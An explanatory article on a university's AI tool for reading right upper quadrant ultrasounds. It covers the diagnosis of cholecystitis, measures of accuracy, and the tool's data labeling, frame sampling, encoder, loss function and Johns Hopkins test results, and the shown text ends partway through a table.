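# The CU Anschutz AI tool for reading right upper quadrant ultrasounds

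## The scan, the tool and the study behind it

A right upper quadrant (RUQ) ultrasound examines the organs under the right ribs: the liver, gallbladder, bile ducts, right kidney and part of the pancreas. Emergency physicians often order it when they suspect that a patient's pain comes from the gallbladder. On 29 October 2026, the University of Colorado Anschutz School of Medicine (CU Anschutz) announced an artificial intelligence tool that reads these scans, drafts the radiologist's report and predicts which patients will have the gallbladder removed. The university's release, Carlson's *AI Tool Could Help Radiologists Interpret Ultrasounds Faster and More Accurately*, followed a longer technical account that came out in January as a preprint, a paper posted online before a journal publishes it.

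Gallstones (cholelithiasis) are solid deposits in the gallbladder, the sac that stores bile, and they often do no harm. A stone that lodges in the gallbladder's outlet can cause cholecystitis, an inflammation of the gallbladder that surgeons commonly treat by removing it (cholecystectomy). About 200,000 people a year in the United States have an acute attack, according to Srivastava, Dhyani and colleagues (2025), in *Ultrasound cystic artery velocity as a predictor for acute cholecystitis*. An attack can be life-threatening. More than a third of the patients whom doctors first suspect of having acute cholecystitis turn out to have something else, according to the American College of Radiology's *ACR Appropriateness Criteria® Right Upper Quadrant Pain* (2022).

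### Recording and reading the scan

In a radiology department, a technician (sonographer) usually records the scan and a radiologist interprets it afterwards, as Evans, Tozer and colleagues (2021) note in *A retrospective evaluation of point of care ultrasound for acute cholecystitis*. Many emergency physicians also scan the gallbladder themselves at the bedside. At Evans and colleagues' hospital in Virginia, a median of 124 minutes passed between the emergency physician's scan and the radiology department's. That gap includes the wait for a technician and the scan itself, which a reading tool would not shorten.

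Sonographers at UT Southwestern, a medical center in Dallas, follow the protocol *Ultrasound* (2025) for this examination. The patient lies on the back, then on the left side, and takes deep breaths that bring the liver and kidney into view. The sonographer presses a curved probe against the skin below or between the ribs and saves still images at set points, along with cine loops, which are short videos recorded as the probe sweeps across an organ. The sonographer images the gallbladder again with the patient on the left side, because a loose stone rolls when the patient turns but a polyp does not. Outpatients fast for six to eight hours beforehand so that the gallbladder fills and the bowel holds less gas. Emergency patients do not have time to fast, and some need another scan later because gas hid the organ or the gallbladder was too empty to judge.

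### Why ultrasound comes first

A patient's history, a physical examination and routine blood tests cannot establish whether the gallbladder is inflamed, so doctors need imaging. For suspected disease of the gallbladder or bile ducts, the American College of Radiology's expert panel rates only ultrasound as "usually appropriate" for the first image. When the cause of a patient's pain is unknown, the panel considers ultrasound and a CT scan with injected contrast equal alternatives, since CT shows the bowel and pancreas better.

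A main reason to use ultrasound is that it detects gallstones well. The panel puts its accuracy for this at 96%, whereas CT finds only about 75% of gallstones because cholesterol stones can look much like the bile around them. Ultrasound also exposes the patient to no radiation. The most accurate test for cholecystitis itself is cholescintigraphy, in which a radioactive tracer travels with the bile and fails to enter a blocked gallbladder, but it takes longer than ultrasound and shows nothing outside the bile system.

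The Infectious Diseases Society of America also recommends ultrasound first, then CT if the result is unclear, in a guideline that Hilbert summarizes for the medical site JournalFeed. All its recommendations are conditional, according to American Family Physician's *Evaluation of Complicated Intra-Abdominal Infections*.

### The signs of an inflamed gallbladder

Someone reading the scan looks first for gallstones, which about 95% of patients with acute cholecystitis have. The wall of an inflamed gallbladder also thickens, and Srivastava and colleagues set the cutoff at 3 millimeters. Fluid may collect around the organ. The sonographer also checks for tenderness by pressing the probe directly over the gallbladder. Pain at that spot, rather than all over the abdomen, is a positive sonographic Murphy sign.

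Each of these findings can mislead. Many people whose pain has another cause also have gallstones. Liver disease can thicken the gallbladder wall, and in critically ill patients the gallbladder often looks abnormal without being inflamed. A patient who has had a painkiller may not react to the probe. UT Southwestern therefore has its sonographers ask about pain medication before they begin, and accepts the Murphy sign only in an alert patient who has had none.

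The Murphy sign does not appear in the ultrasound images. A radiologist who reads the scan later knows of it only if the sonographer wrote it down, and software that analyzes only the images cannot detect it. The sign is not among the 18 conditions that the tool looks for in the preprint.

Much else depends on the sonographer, because neither a radiologist nor a program can read what the sonographer did not record. Air in the bowel hides the pancreas, though a skilled sonographer can sometimes push the air aside with gradual pressure. Even in the large hospital collection behind the tool, 34% of the reports describe the pancreas as poorly seen. A stone wedged in the neck of the gallbladder may look like a loose one until the patient stands or rolls over.

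### Four measures of accuracy

Srivastava and colleagues went through a year of RUQ scans from one emergency department, 405 patients in all. Surgery or drainage confirmed acute cholecystitis in 65 of them, and the other 340 served as controls. The scans showed gallstones in 61 of the 65 and in 159 of the 340. Taking "has stones" as a crude test for cholecystitis gives these results:

- Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of patients with the condition whom the test flags. Here it is 61 of 65, or 94%.
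- Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the test leaves unflagged: 181 of 340, or 53%.
- Precision, or positive predictive value, is the share of flagged patients who have the condition. The test flags 220 people and is right about 61, so precision is 28%.

Precision depends on how common the condition is. In a clinic where cholecystitis is less common, the same test could keep its sensitivity and specificity, but a larger share of its positive results would be false.

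An AI model typically gives each patient a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the score counts as a positive result. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) evaluates the scores without depending on that threshold. It is the chance that a random patient with the condition scores higher than a random patient without it. Suppose two patients with cholecystitis score 0.9 and 0.4, and two without it score 0.6 and 0.1. The patient with cholecystitis scores higher in three of the four possible pairs of one patient with it and one without, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

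AUROC alone doesn't show how many patients a test will miss. Srivastava and colleagues also measured the speed of blood in the artery that feeds the gallbladder. This speed rises with inflammation, and the measurement had an AUROC of 0.77. At a threshold of 40 centimeters per second, it detected 58% of the cholecystitis cases and correctly ruled out the disease in 84% of the controls. At 30 centimeters per second, those figures were 77% and 69%.

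### How accurate people are

*Diagnostic performance of ultrasound in acute cholecystitis* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2023) provides the broadest estimate for human operators, pooling 40 studies with 8,652 patients. Ultrasound had a sensitivity of 71% and a specificity of 85%, so it missed roughly three in ten cases and raised a false alarm in about one in seven patients without the disease. Sensitivity and specificity were 68% and 87% for radiologists, 71% and 92% for emergency physicians, and 79% and 76% for surgeons, but the differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

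Huang and colleagues also pooled the results for individual signs, using seven or eight studies for each. Comparing their figures with those from Srivastava and colleagues shows how much a sign's value can vary between groups of patients.

| Sign | Sensitivity / specificity, Huang and colleagues | Sensitivity / specificity, Srivastava and colleagues | Precision, Srivastava and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
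| Gallstones | 88% / 71% | 94% / 53% | 28% |
| Thick wall | 45% / 84% | 78% / 67% | 31% |
| Fluid around the gallbladder | 26% / 92% | 42% / 85% | 35% |
| Murphy sign | 51% / 75% | 37% / 93% | 49% |

Each of these percentages depends on the reference standard, which is what the researchers treated as the truth. In 32 of the 40 pooled studies, the standard included pathology (laboratory examination of the removed gallbladder), either alone or with other evidence such as follow-up. The other eight used a final diagnosis, follow-up or the radiology department's own ultrasound. Five of those eight used only the radiology ultrasound, so they measured agreement between two ultrasound examinations and could not detect an error present in both.

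Pathology also has a drawback, because only patients who had surgery have pathology results. Huang and colleagues judged more than a quarter of the studies to be at high risk of bias in how they selected patients. The results also varied a great deal between studies, so the 71% is best taken as the middle of a wide range. The review left out studies of cholecystitis without stones, which makes up roughly a tenth of acute cases.

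The study by Evans and colleagues, one of the 40, shows how much the results depend on the standard used to judge the scans. When the standard was the discharge diagnosis, the radiology department's scans had a sensitivity of 76% and a specificity of 97%, compared with 67% and 88% for the emergency physicians' scans. But the doctors who wrote the discharge diagnosis may well have relied on the radiology scan. Among the 53 patients whose cholecystitis was confirmed at surgery, radiology had recognized it in 37 (70%) and the emergency physicians in 30 (57%).

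Newer figures from single hospital groups are no more settled. Castaneda and Afaneh (2026), in *Diagnostic Concordance of CT and Ultrasound With Operative Findings in Acute Cholecystitis*, reviewed 224 patients in Ohio who had surgery and whose pathology confirmed acute cholecystitis. Ultrasound had detected it in 93 of the 156 who had that scan, or 60%, even though the researchers counted hedged wording such as "cannot exclude" as positive if the report raised concern. CT detected about 72%. Among patients whose gallbladder tissue had begun to die, the group in most danger, ultrasound detected only 6 of 24 cases. Everyone in the study had cholecystitis, so it could not measure specificity.

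*Comparative evaluation of ultrasound and computed tomography* (Mahamid, Zeina and colleagues, 2026) also covers confirmed cases, 134 in all, but reports much higher rates of ultrasound findings. Wall thickening was visible in 98.5% of patients and surrounding fluid in 75%, compared with 58% and 37% in Castaneda and Afaneh's Ohio study. The patients differed, and so did the way the images were read. Two radiologists reviewed every image for Mahamid and colleagues, whereas Castaneda and Afaneh used radiologists' reports from ordinary practice. Some of the difference may therefore come from what busy radiologists notice or write down, which a drafting tool could improve.

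None of these numbers can be used directly to judge the tool. They mostly measure how well ultrasound findings match tissue taken during surgery or the patient's eventual diagnosis. The tool's developers compared its list of findings with radiologists' reports on the same scans, so a tool that repeated every oversight in those reports would get a perfect score.

### The tool in outline

The tool, which the developers label US-Agent in one figure of the preprint, works in three stages. First, a classifier examines 32 frames from the scan and estimates the probability of each of 18 conditions. A vision-language model, which takes in images and text and produces text, then uses the frames and the classifier's findings to draft a report for a radiologist to check, edit and sign. Finally, a language model uses the report, the patient's details and diagnosis codes to give a yes-or-no prediction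 of whether the patient will need a cholecystectomy. If the classifier misses a stone, the report can omit it too, leaving the last model without that evidence for its prediction.

Harrison Bai, a radiologist and visiting associate professor at CU Anschutz, is the study's senior author. "The goal is not to replace the physician," he says in Carlson's article. He wants the tool to write preliminary reports for a trained radiologist to evaluate, and he expects this to save time.

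### Two accounts of one study

The preprint dates from January 2026. *Nature Communications* published the study on 7 September 2026, and the CU Anschutz release followed on 29 October.

Nearly all the data in the preprint come from Johns Hopkins, which supplied 9,189 cases from July 2016 to December 2023. The developers trained the classifier and the report writer on 8,269 of them and kept 920 for testing. Stanford University supplied 108 cases, and Second Xiangya Hospital in Changsha, China, supplied 257. The developers used these cases for external validation, which means testing a model on patients from hospitals that supplied no training data. The total given in the preprint is 9,555 scans, one more than the sum of the three groups. Brown University also took part in the study, though neither account lists it as a source of scans.

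The release lists 16 diagnoses, while the preprint has 18 conditions. The roughly 11,000 scans in the release came from Stanford, Johns Hopkins and Colorado, where Bai now works. That list omits the Chinese hospital, whose scans gave the classifier its worst results in the preprint. It is unclear whether the developers dropped that test from the published study or the university left it out of a short news article. The developers evidently changed the data between January and September and may also have retrained the model, so results in the preprint may not hold for the published tool.

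The technical detail in the following sections comes from the preprint, and the account of the published version comes from the release. Neither comes from the text of the journal article.

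## Preparing the scans and labels

To train the classifier, the developers needed every scan in one format and a list of the conditions each scan showed. Hospital archives supply neither, so the developers made both from ordinary hospital records. Guo, Li and colleagues describe the process in their January 2026 preprint, *A multitask framework for automated interpretation of multi-frame right upper quadrant ultrasound*.

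### Three groups of patients

The Johns Hopkins patients all had their ultrasound for a clinical reason. The two groups for external validation are much smaller.

| | Johns Hopkins | Stanford | Second Xiangya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 9,189 | 108 | 257 |
| Images | 594,099 | 3,240 | 3,178 |
| Images per case (average) | 64.7 | 30.0 | 12.4 |
| Share with gallstones | 55.5% | 41.7% | 95.3% |
| Share with cholecystitis | 8.7% | 4.6% | 100% |

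Every patient in the Second Xiangya group has cholecystitis, so the group is evidently a selected set of gallbladder patients rather than a sample of everyone who came for a scan. The Stanford group looks more like ordinary practice, but only five of its 108 patients (4.6%) have cholecystitis.

The developers adjusted the training based on the model's errors on validation cases, which are set aside for checking progress. The 8,269 training cases and 920 test cases make up the whole Johns Hopkins group, so the validation cases must have come from one of those sets, but the developers do not specify which. If they used the test cases, the test results would be somewhat too good.

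The researchers excluded cases with incomplete data and scans too technically limited to interpret, but did not report how many. This makes sense for training, because a scan nobody can read has no reliable label. In a test, it removes the patients on whom any reader would do worst. Suppose 110 patients have gallstones, and a tool detects them in 80 of the 100 with readable scans but only 3 of the 10 whose scans are nearly useless. Testing only on the readable scans would give a sensitivity of 80%, but across all 110 patients it would be about 75%.

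A radiologist who cannot read a scan can ask for another one, but the classifier has no general way to flag a scan as unreadable. Its only output about image quality is "pancreas poorly visualized."

### From reports to labels

The radiologists' reports followed templates with set sections and standard terms, but they contained no list of findings that a computer could use directly. To make one, the developers ran Llama 3 70B Instruct, a language model from Meta, on local computers. The model labeled each report yes or no for each of 42 conditions, based on the Findings and Impression sections. This produced 37,849 positive labels, an average of 3.8 per patient.

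The preprint's label counts don't quite match the study's stated total. For example, gallstones appear in 5,390 reports, given as 54.1%, which implies about 9,960 reports, roughly 400 more than stated. Perhaps the developers counted the labels before they removed unsuitable cases.

A yes-or-no label also can't record uncertainty. If a radiologist writes that early cholecystitis "cannot be excluded", the model still has to label the condition as present or absent. The developers don't describe how the model handled such wording, or whether it treated a condition that the report never mentioned as absent.

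### The conditions left out

The classifier covers only the 18 conditions that appeared in more than 5% of cases, which account for 87% of all positive labels. Rare conditions are hard to learn because a model that always predicts that a condition is absent will be right 99.8% of the time if the condition appears in 0.2% of scans. They are also hard to test, since 920 test cases would probably include only about 13 with stones in the bile duct and two with a blocked portal vein, the vein that carries blood from the intestines to the liver.

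But a condition's frequency has little to do with its urgency. The cutoff removed bile duct stones (1.4% of cases), which can cause jaundice and serious infection, and portal vein occlusion (0.2%), which can deprive the bowel of blood. It also removed pancreatitis (1.3%), kidneys swollen by blocked urine (1.8%), suspicious kidney masses (0.5%) and liver masses of any kind (4.8%). It kept kidney cysts, which are usually harmless.

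Medical renal disease, a general term for damage to the kidney tissue, met the cutoff with 510 cases, while the Murphy sign narrowly missed it with 497.

Some of the missing conditions can cause signs that the classifier does have labels for. For example, a stone in the bile duct can widen the duct, and common bile duct dilation is one of the 18 labels. The report-writing model was also trained on the full Findings text, so it could mention a bile duct stone even though the classifier has no label for one.

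### What a label means

A positive label for cholecystitis means that Llama found the condition in a radiologist's report, not that surgery or pathology confirmed it. So if the classifier detects a case the radiologist missed, the test counts it as a false positive.

The number of patients identified depends on the source of the diagnosis. The report labels give 844 cases of cholecystitis, but the developers found 2,170 patients when they used diagnosis codes to choose a group for the surgery predictor.

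In *Distinguishing Extraction Failures and Clinical Discordance with LLM Uncertainty on Radiology Reports*, Aguirre-Chavez, Malkasian and colleagues (2026) separated errors in reading the report from errors in the report. They had language models extract the degree of narrowing in heart arteries from CT reports. Radiologists who read the same reports agreed with the models almost perfectly (kappa 0.96 to 0.97). Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The extracted results agreed much less with invasive angiography, in which doctors inject dye into the arteries through a catheter (kappa 0.41 to 0.45). The researchers could check both steps for 42 arteries in which the CT report and the angiogram disagreed about a serious blockage, and the model had extracted the CT result correctly in 38 of them.

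A language model that extracts information from reports accurately also copies the radiologists' mistakes. This applies to ultrasound as well as heart CT, although the size of the gap will not be the same because the examinations differ.

### How accurate the extraction may be

Guo and colleagues do not report checking Llama's labels against a person's reading of the same reports, so any estimate of the error rate has to come from other studies. They do acknowledge that labels made this way may lose fine diagnostic detail.

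The closest study is *LEAVS* (Bigolin Lanfredi, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025), which used a language model of similar size to label abdominal CT reports and compared its labels with the majority vote of human labelers on 200 reports. The overall F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.89. It was 0.91 with Llama 3.3 70B, a later relative of the model that produced the ultrasound labels.

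The model did worse on the gallbladder. It missed a quarter of the findings that people had marked as spread through the organ without clear borders. It missed almost none of the findings with a measurable edge, but about four in ten of its positive labels for them were wrong. These figures rest on only 36 and 27 positive cases. The method also used a long series of questions for each organ, which the ultrasound developers may not have done.

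A single, plainly worded finding is much easier to extract. *Automated identification of incidental hepatic steatosis on Emergency Department imaging* tested three OpenAI models on CT reports from 200 adults, and the models identified fatty liver with 96% to 99% accuracy. The label for fatty liver, one of the 18 conditions, is probably among the most reliable.

*Who Fails Where?* (Li, Deslandes and colleagues, 2026) tested models on ultrasound reports, though for endometriosis. The best model filled in 86% of the fields correctly, compared with 98% for a research assistant, and had the most trouble with negation and clinical terms. Llama 3 70B is much larger and should do better, but larger models still make mistakes. In *Automatic Extraction of Structured Information from Brain MRI Reports* (Mouheb, Pomp and colleagues, 2026), Llama 3.1 70B did significantly worse on Dutch reports than both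 human annotators for three of 24 items, all three of which appeared in relatively few reports.

Translation can cause errors too, which matters if the reports from Changsha were in Chinese. When Mouheb and colleagues had the model translate their reports into English, it often turned a local term for thin, streak-like brain infarcts into "small infarct." Accuracy on that item fell from 66% to 37%.

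Small error rates also add up across many labels. In *Large Language Model-Based Uncertainty-Adjusted Label Extraction for Artificial Intelligence Model Development* (2025), GPT-4o extracted each label from X-ray reports with 98% to 99% accuracy, but only 74% to 86% of the reports had every label right. If each of 18 labels were 99% accurate and the errors were independent, about 83% of patients would have every label right.

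Label errors then distort the classifier's test results, especially for uncommon conditions. Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025) simulated this effect in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*. If 100 of 1,000 patients have a condition, and a language model labels all 100 correctly but also wrongly labels 10% of the other 900 as positive, there are 190 positive labels. A perfect classifier flags only the 100 real cases, so its measured sensitivity is 100 out of 190, or 53%. If the language model mislabels only 1% of the patients without the condition, the measured sensitivity is 92%.

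Cholecystitis has a prevalence of 8.5%, which is in the range where this matters, so the classifier may be better than its scores suggest. But the simulation assumes random errors. If Llama consistently misread a certain phrase, the classifier could learn the same mistake from the training labels and be marked correct for repeating it in the test.

Checking a few hundred reports by hand would show how large the problem is, and a newer model could be used to select which ones to check. In *Large Language Model-Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels*, Yamagishi (2026) used GPT-5.4 to relabel 24,434 chest CT reports from a public dataset. The new labels matched the existing ones 96.4% of the time. A radiologist reviewed a sample of 97 disagreements and supported the new label in 72.

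### Choosing 32 frames

The classifier takes exactly 32 frames per patient, but the cine loops range from under 20 frames to over 200. From a longer loop, the developers take 32 frames at even intervals. If the loop has N frames, numbered from 0 to N − 1, and the 32 places to fill are numbered k = 0 to 31, then place k receives frame

i_k = floor(k(N − 1)/31)

where "floor" means rounding down to a whole number. In a 200-frame loop, N − 1 is 199, and each step is 199/31, or about 6.42 frames:

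| Place (k) | k × 199/31 | Frame chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 6.42 | 6 |
| 2 | 12.84 | 12 |
| 3 | 19.26 | 19 |
| … | … | … |
| 30 | 192.58 | 192 |
| 31 | 199 | 199 |

The formula always includes the first and last frames and gives the same result every time. It discards 168 of the 200 frames. Little is lost in a slow sweep, because neighboring frames look almost identical. But the formula skips five or six frames between chosen ones, which is about a fifth of a second at 30 frames per second, so it could miss a small stone that is visible only that briefly.

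If a loop has fewer than 32 frames, its frames repeat from the beginning until all 32 places are filled. A 20-frame loop fills them with frames 1 to 20, then frames 1 to 12 again. The repeated frames add no information, but they may give the early part of the sweep extra weight.

The formula works on one loop, but a sonographer usually saves several in one examination. Guo and colleagues do not explain how they get one set of 32 frames from several loops. If they join the loops end to end, the 32 frames have to cover the liver, gallbladder, kidney and pancreas, and an organ may get only a few. If they use a single loop, the classifier may get no frames of some organs.

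The image counts also seem to conflict with their description of loops shorter than 32 frames as a minority. The average case has 30 images at Stanford and 12 at Second Xiangya. If each image is one frame, a typical case from either hospital needs padding to reach 32, and a 12-image case has to use every frame two or three times. Twelve images look more like a set of saved stills than a video. Stanford's average is exactly 30, so someone may have exported a fixed number for each patient. The classifier probably had less information per case from these hospitals than from Johns Hopkins, which could partly explain its weaker results on their scans.

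### Cropping and shrinking the images

An automated program crops each frame to the fan-shaped area that the probe scans. It removes on-screen text, heart tracings and display markers, some of which could reveal the answer. For example, if sonographers type "stone" next to the stones they see, a model can learn to recognize the word instead of the stone. The program then resizes the frame to 224 by 224 pixels and converts each pixel's brightness to a number between 0 and 1.

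The developers did not compare results with and without these steps, so any loss of accuracy can only be inferred. One likely loss is information about size, because the program probably removes both the depth scale normally shown on an ultrasound screen and the markers sonographers place on the image to measure organs.

If an image reaches 15 centimeters into the body and fills all 224 pixels from top to bottom, each pixel covers 0.67 millimeters, and a gallbladder wall at the 3-millimeter cutoff for thickening is about 4.5 pixels thick. At a depth of 20 centimeters, the same wall is about 3.4 pixels thick, the same as a normal 2.25-millimeter wall in the first image. Without the depth scale, the classifier cannot distinguish the two by thickness alone. It would have to rely on other clues, such as the wall's size relative to nearby structures.

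Four of the 18 conditions depend directly on size: gallbladder wall thickening, gallbladder distention, common bile duct dilation and an enlarged liver. Resizing could also blur tiny stones and the fine texture of the liver. If the program stretches non-square frames to fit, it also changes the proportions of the organs.

Removing the text may also hide how the patient was lying, which sonographers often note on the screen. A radiologist can use that note to tell whether a stone rolled when the patient turned.

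## Detecting abnormalities in the images

The classifier takes the 32 prepared frames and returns 18 scores between 0 and 1, one for each condition. An image encoder first turns each frame into a list of 768 numbers. A pooling step merges the 32 lists into a single list for the patient, and a final layer converts that list into the 18 scores. Each condition has its own threshold, which turns the score into a yes or no.

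### Turning each frame into numbers

The encoder is the Ultrasound Foundation Model (USFM), which a group based mainly at Fudan University in Shanghai trained on 2,187,915 ultrasound images, most of them unlabeled (Jiao, Zhou and colleagues, 2024, *USFM*). USFM is a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into small squares and relates each square to all the others. A frame of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels.

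Jiao and colleagues trained the network without labels by damaging each image and having the network restore it. They replaced random squares with the image's average brightness. They also filtered out some of the image's frequencies, which removes broad shapes or fine texture depending on the frequency. A network can restore these images well only if it has learned what tissue borders, shadows and textures normally look like.

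Few of these images show the organs in a right upper quadrant scan. Breast scans make up 92% of the collection, and only 8,987 images (0.4%) fall under "abdomen." Jiao and colleagues compensated by sampling images of the rarer organs more often, which raises the abdomen's share of the training to between 3.5% and 9%, depending on whether their formula applies to each image or to each organ. Guo and colleagues then continued the training on their own scans. Their 8,269 training cases contain about 265,000 frames, roughly 30 times the number of abdominal images in the original collection.

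### Combining 32 frames into one patient

A gallstone may be visible in only two or three of the 32 frames, and a plain average would dilute them. The classifier therefore learns how much weight to give each frame, a method called attention pooling. Guo and colleagues do not print their formula. The standard one comes from *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning* (2018), and *Kernel Self-Attention in Deep Multiple Instance Learning* (2020) gives it in full:

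z = a_1 h_1 + a_2 h_2 + … + a_32 h_32

a_k = exp(s_k) / [exp(s_1) + exp(s_2) + … + exp(s_32)]

s_k = wᵀ tanh(V h_k)

h_k is the list of 768 numbers for frame k, and z is the list for the patient. The matrix V holds learned weights that mix the 768 numbers into a new list. The tanh function maps each entry to a value between −1 and 1, and w holds the learned weights used to sum the entries into a single score, s_k. Taking the exponential makes every score positive, and dividing by the total makes the 32 weights add up to 1.

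Suppose one frame has a score of 3 and the other 31 have a score of 0. Since exp(3) is 20.1 and exp(0) is 1, the first frame gets 20.1/51.1, or 39%, of the weight, and the others get about 2% each. In a plain average, every frame would get 3.1%.

The formula gives the same result whatever order the frames come in, and USFM processes each frame separately. The design as described therefore cannot use the motion in the scan, although Guo and colleagues describe their even sampling of frames as a way to preserve it. For example, the classifier cannot follow a stone as it rolls, which a radiologist watching the video can do. *Kernel Self-Attention in Deep Multiple Instance Learning* identifies this independence between frames as the method's most important limitation and adds a step that relates the frames to one another before pooling.

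All 18 conditions also share one set of weights. If a frame of the gallbladder gets 39% of the total weight, less is left for the frames that show the kidney. The weights could still help a radiologist check the result because they show which frames counted most, though not which condition a frame counted toward or where in the frame the abnormality lies.

For each condition, the final layer multiplies the patient's 768 numbers by a separate set of learned weights, adds the results, and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. The 18 scores do not have to add up to 1, since a patient can have gallstones, a thick gallbladder wall and a fatty liver at the same time.

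The thresholds range from 0.15 for medical renal disease to 0.52 for gallstones. Guo and colleagues call them "dynamically learned" and "optimal," but do not say what they optimized or which patients' data they used to set the thresholds.

### Why rare conditions need a different loss

Training adjusts the network to reduce its loss, a number that measures how wrong its scores are. The loss is usually cross-entropy, which for a score p is −log(p) if the patient has the condition and −log(1 − p) if not.

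Cross-entropy works poorly for a rare condition. Of 1,000 patients at Johns Hopkins, about 85 have cholecystitis and 915 do not. If the network gives every patient a score of 0.1 early in training, cross-entropy pushes the score toward the right answer for each patient with a force equal to the error: 0.9 upward for a patient with cholecystitis and 0.1 downward for a patient without it. The upward forces add up to 76.5 and the downward forces to 91.5, so the score falls, even though 0.1 was already a good score for the 915 and far too low for the 85. The network can reduce the loss most quickly by giving everyone a low score, without learning what an inflamed gallbladder looks like.

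Guo and colleagues instead used asymmetric loss, which Ben-Baruch, Ridnik and colleagues (2020), in *Asymmetric Loss For Multi-Label Classification*, designed for this problem. It has separate formulas for patients with and without the condition:

Condition present: loss = −(1 − p)^γ₊ × log(p)

Condition absent: loss = −(p_m)^γ₋ × log(1 − p_m), where p_m = max(p − m, 0)

The exponents γ₊ and γ₋ control how quickly the loss shrinks as the score approaches the right answer. The margin m removes the loss completely when a patient without the condition already has a score below m. Ben-Baruch and colleagues usually set γ₊ to 0, γ₋ to 4 and m to 0.05. With γ₊ at 0, patients who have the condition keep the ordinary cross-entropy loss, while the loss for those without it changes as follows:

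| Score for a patient without the condition | Cross-entropy loss | Asymmetric loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.030 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.105 | 0.0000003 |
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.025 |
| 0.90 | 2.303 | 0.990 |

In the example above, the downward force from the 915 patients without cholecystitis drops from 91.5 to about 0.003, so the 85 patients with it determine what the network learns. Patients without the condition affect training again when their scores are high, which happens when something else resembles an inflamed gallbladder.

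The formula also reduces the harm from some wrong labels. If the network gives a very high score to a patient labeled "no," the label may be wrong, and the formula pushes the score down less strongly as it approaches 1. This is useful when a language model has extracted the labels from reports. However, Guo and colleagues also gave double weight to the 30% of patients with the highest loss. Mislabeled patients are probably overrepresented in that group, so the extra weight works against this protection.

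Guo and colleagues do not report training the classifier without the asymmetric loss, so how much it helped is unknown. Ben-Baruch and colleagues tested the loss on MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with 80 possible labels, where replacing cross-entropy with it raised the average precision from 84.0% to 86.6%. The average MS-COCO photograph has 3.6% of the possible labels, while the average ultrasound patient has about 18% of the 18 conditions. The imbalance between present and absent labels is therefore milder in the ultrasound data, so the benefit may be smaller.

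Guo and colleagues also gave rarer conditions up to ten times the weight of common ones. Ben-Baruch and colleagues had deliberately left such fixed weights out of their method because they interact with the exponents, which makes both harder to set.

As a side effect, the scores are not probabilities. With the usual settings, a network that had learned nothing about cholecystitis would give everyone a score of about 0.46, although only 8.5% have it. Guo and colleagues do not report their settings, but their low thresholds for rare conditions suggest they used milder ones. Even so, a score of 0.19 does not mean a 19% chance of disease.

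### Results at Johns Hopkins

On the 920 test patients, the classifier had a macro AUROC of 0.826, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.814 to 0.838. The macro AUROC is the plain average over the 18 conditions. Nine of them show the range:

| Condition | Prevalence | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) | 10.2% | 0.939 | 51.8% | 97.1% |
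| Fatty liver | 21.8% | 0.912 | 63.5% | 94.2% |
| Ascites (fluid in the abdomen) | 13.4% | 0.899 | 54.4% | 96.8% |
| Medical renal disease | 5.1% | 0.899 | 12.7% | 99.2% |
| Gallstones | 54.1% | 0.879 | 77.7% | 89.4% |
| Gallbladder wall thickening | 21.1% | 0.832 | 48.1% | 92.7% |
| Cholecystitis | 8.5% | 0.776 | 15.6% | 97.8% |
| Fluid around the gallbladder | 10.6% | 0.757 | 8.9% | 98.5% |
| Pancreas poorly visualized | 34.2% | 0.670 | 47.8% | 83.4% |

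Large pockets of fluid are among the easiest findings to detect, probably because fluid looks black next to gray tissue on ultrasound. A thin rim of fluid around the gallbladder is much harder to detect. "Pancreas poorly visualized," the only label about image quality, has the lowest AUROC.

Guo and colleagues found no link between a condition's prevalence and its AUROC (a correlation of −0.04), and interpret this as a sign that the model handles imbalance well. That is true of how it ranks patients, but not of its yes-or-no results, where sensitivity is below 40% for all five conditions with a prevalence below 10%. The classifier flags only about one in eight patients with medical renal disease, even though that condition has the same AUROC as ascites.

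### How much the ultrasound pretraining helped

To measure what USFM contributed, Guo and colleagues replaced it with ResNet-50, an older general-purpose network pretrained on ordinary photographs, and repeated the training. The macro AUROC was 0.761 with ResNet-50 and 0.824 with USFM. The gain was largest for gallstones (0.706 to 0.898) and gallbladder wall thickening (0.672 to 0.854). The AUROC for cholecystitis rose from 0.696 to 0.778. USFM did slightly worse on cirrhosis, ascites, coarse liver texture and a poorly visualized pancreas.

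The comparison between ResNet-50 and USFM changes the architecture and the training images at once. Both networks also used the same learning rate and other settings, which may suit one better than the other.

Jiao and colleagues' own tests help to separate the two effects. They compared USFM with a vision transformer pretrained on photographs and with DenseNet121, a convolutional network of the same general type as ResNet-50:

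| Task | Pretrained on photographs | DenseNet121 | USFM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast tumors: benign, malignant or none | 81.2% | 85.7% | 87.7% |
| Which abdominal organ an image shows | 90.0% | 91.7% | about 93% |
| Which part of a fetus or mother an image shows | 83.6% | 91.6% | 93.6% |

Ultrasound pretraining therefore seems to help a vision transformer, but the lead over DenseNet121 is only one or two percentage points. Guo and colleagues might have seen a smaller gain against a stronger convolutional network. The abdominal test is also easy, with 366 images and no diseases to find.

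The preprint also claims that all the design choices together raised the macro AUROC by 14.2% over the ResNet-50 baseline. A 14.2% increase from the baseline of 0.761 would give 0.869, which is higher than any macro AUROC the developers report. The text refers to a numbered table for the step-by-step results, but the table with that number compares hospitals.

A larger set of relevant scans might help more than these refinements. For *Towards Real-World Ultrasound Understanding*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) assembled 1.5 million real ultrasound examinations, more than 160 times the number in the Johns Hopkins group. They argue that the amount of data and how closely it matches clinical practice matter more than complex architectures or elaborate training.

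### Cholecystitis in 1,000 patients

Cholecystitis is the most urgent of the 18 conditions for many patients who have this scan. Among 1,000 patients like those at Johns Hopkins, the classifier's sensitivity of 15.6% and specificity of 97.8% would give these results:

| | Report mentions cholecystitis | Report does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 13 | 20 | 33 |
| Not flagged | 72 | 895 | 967 |
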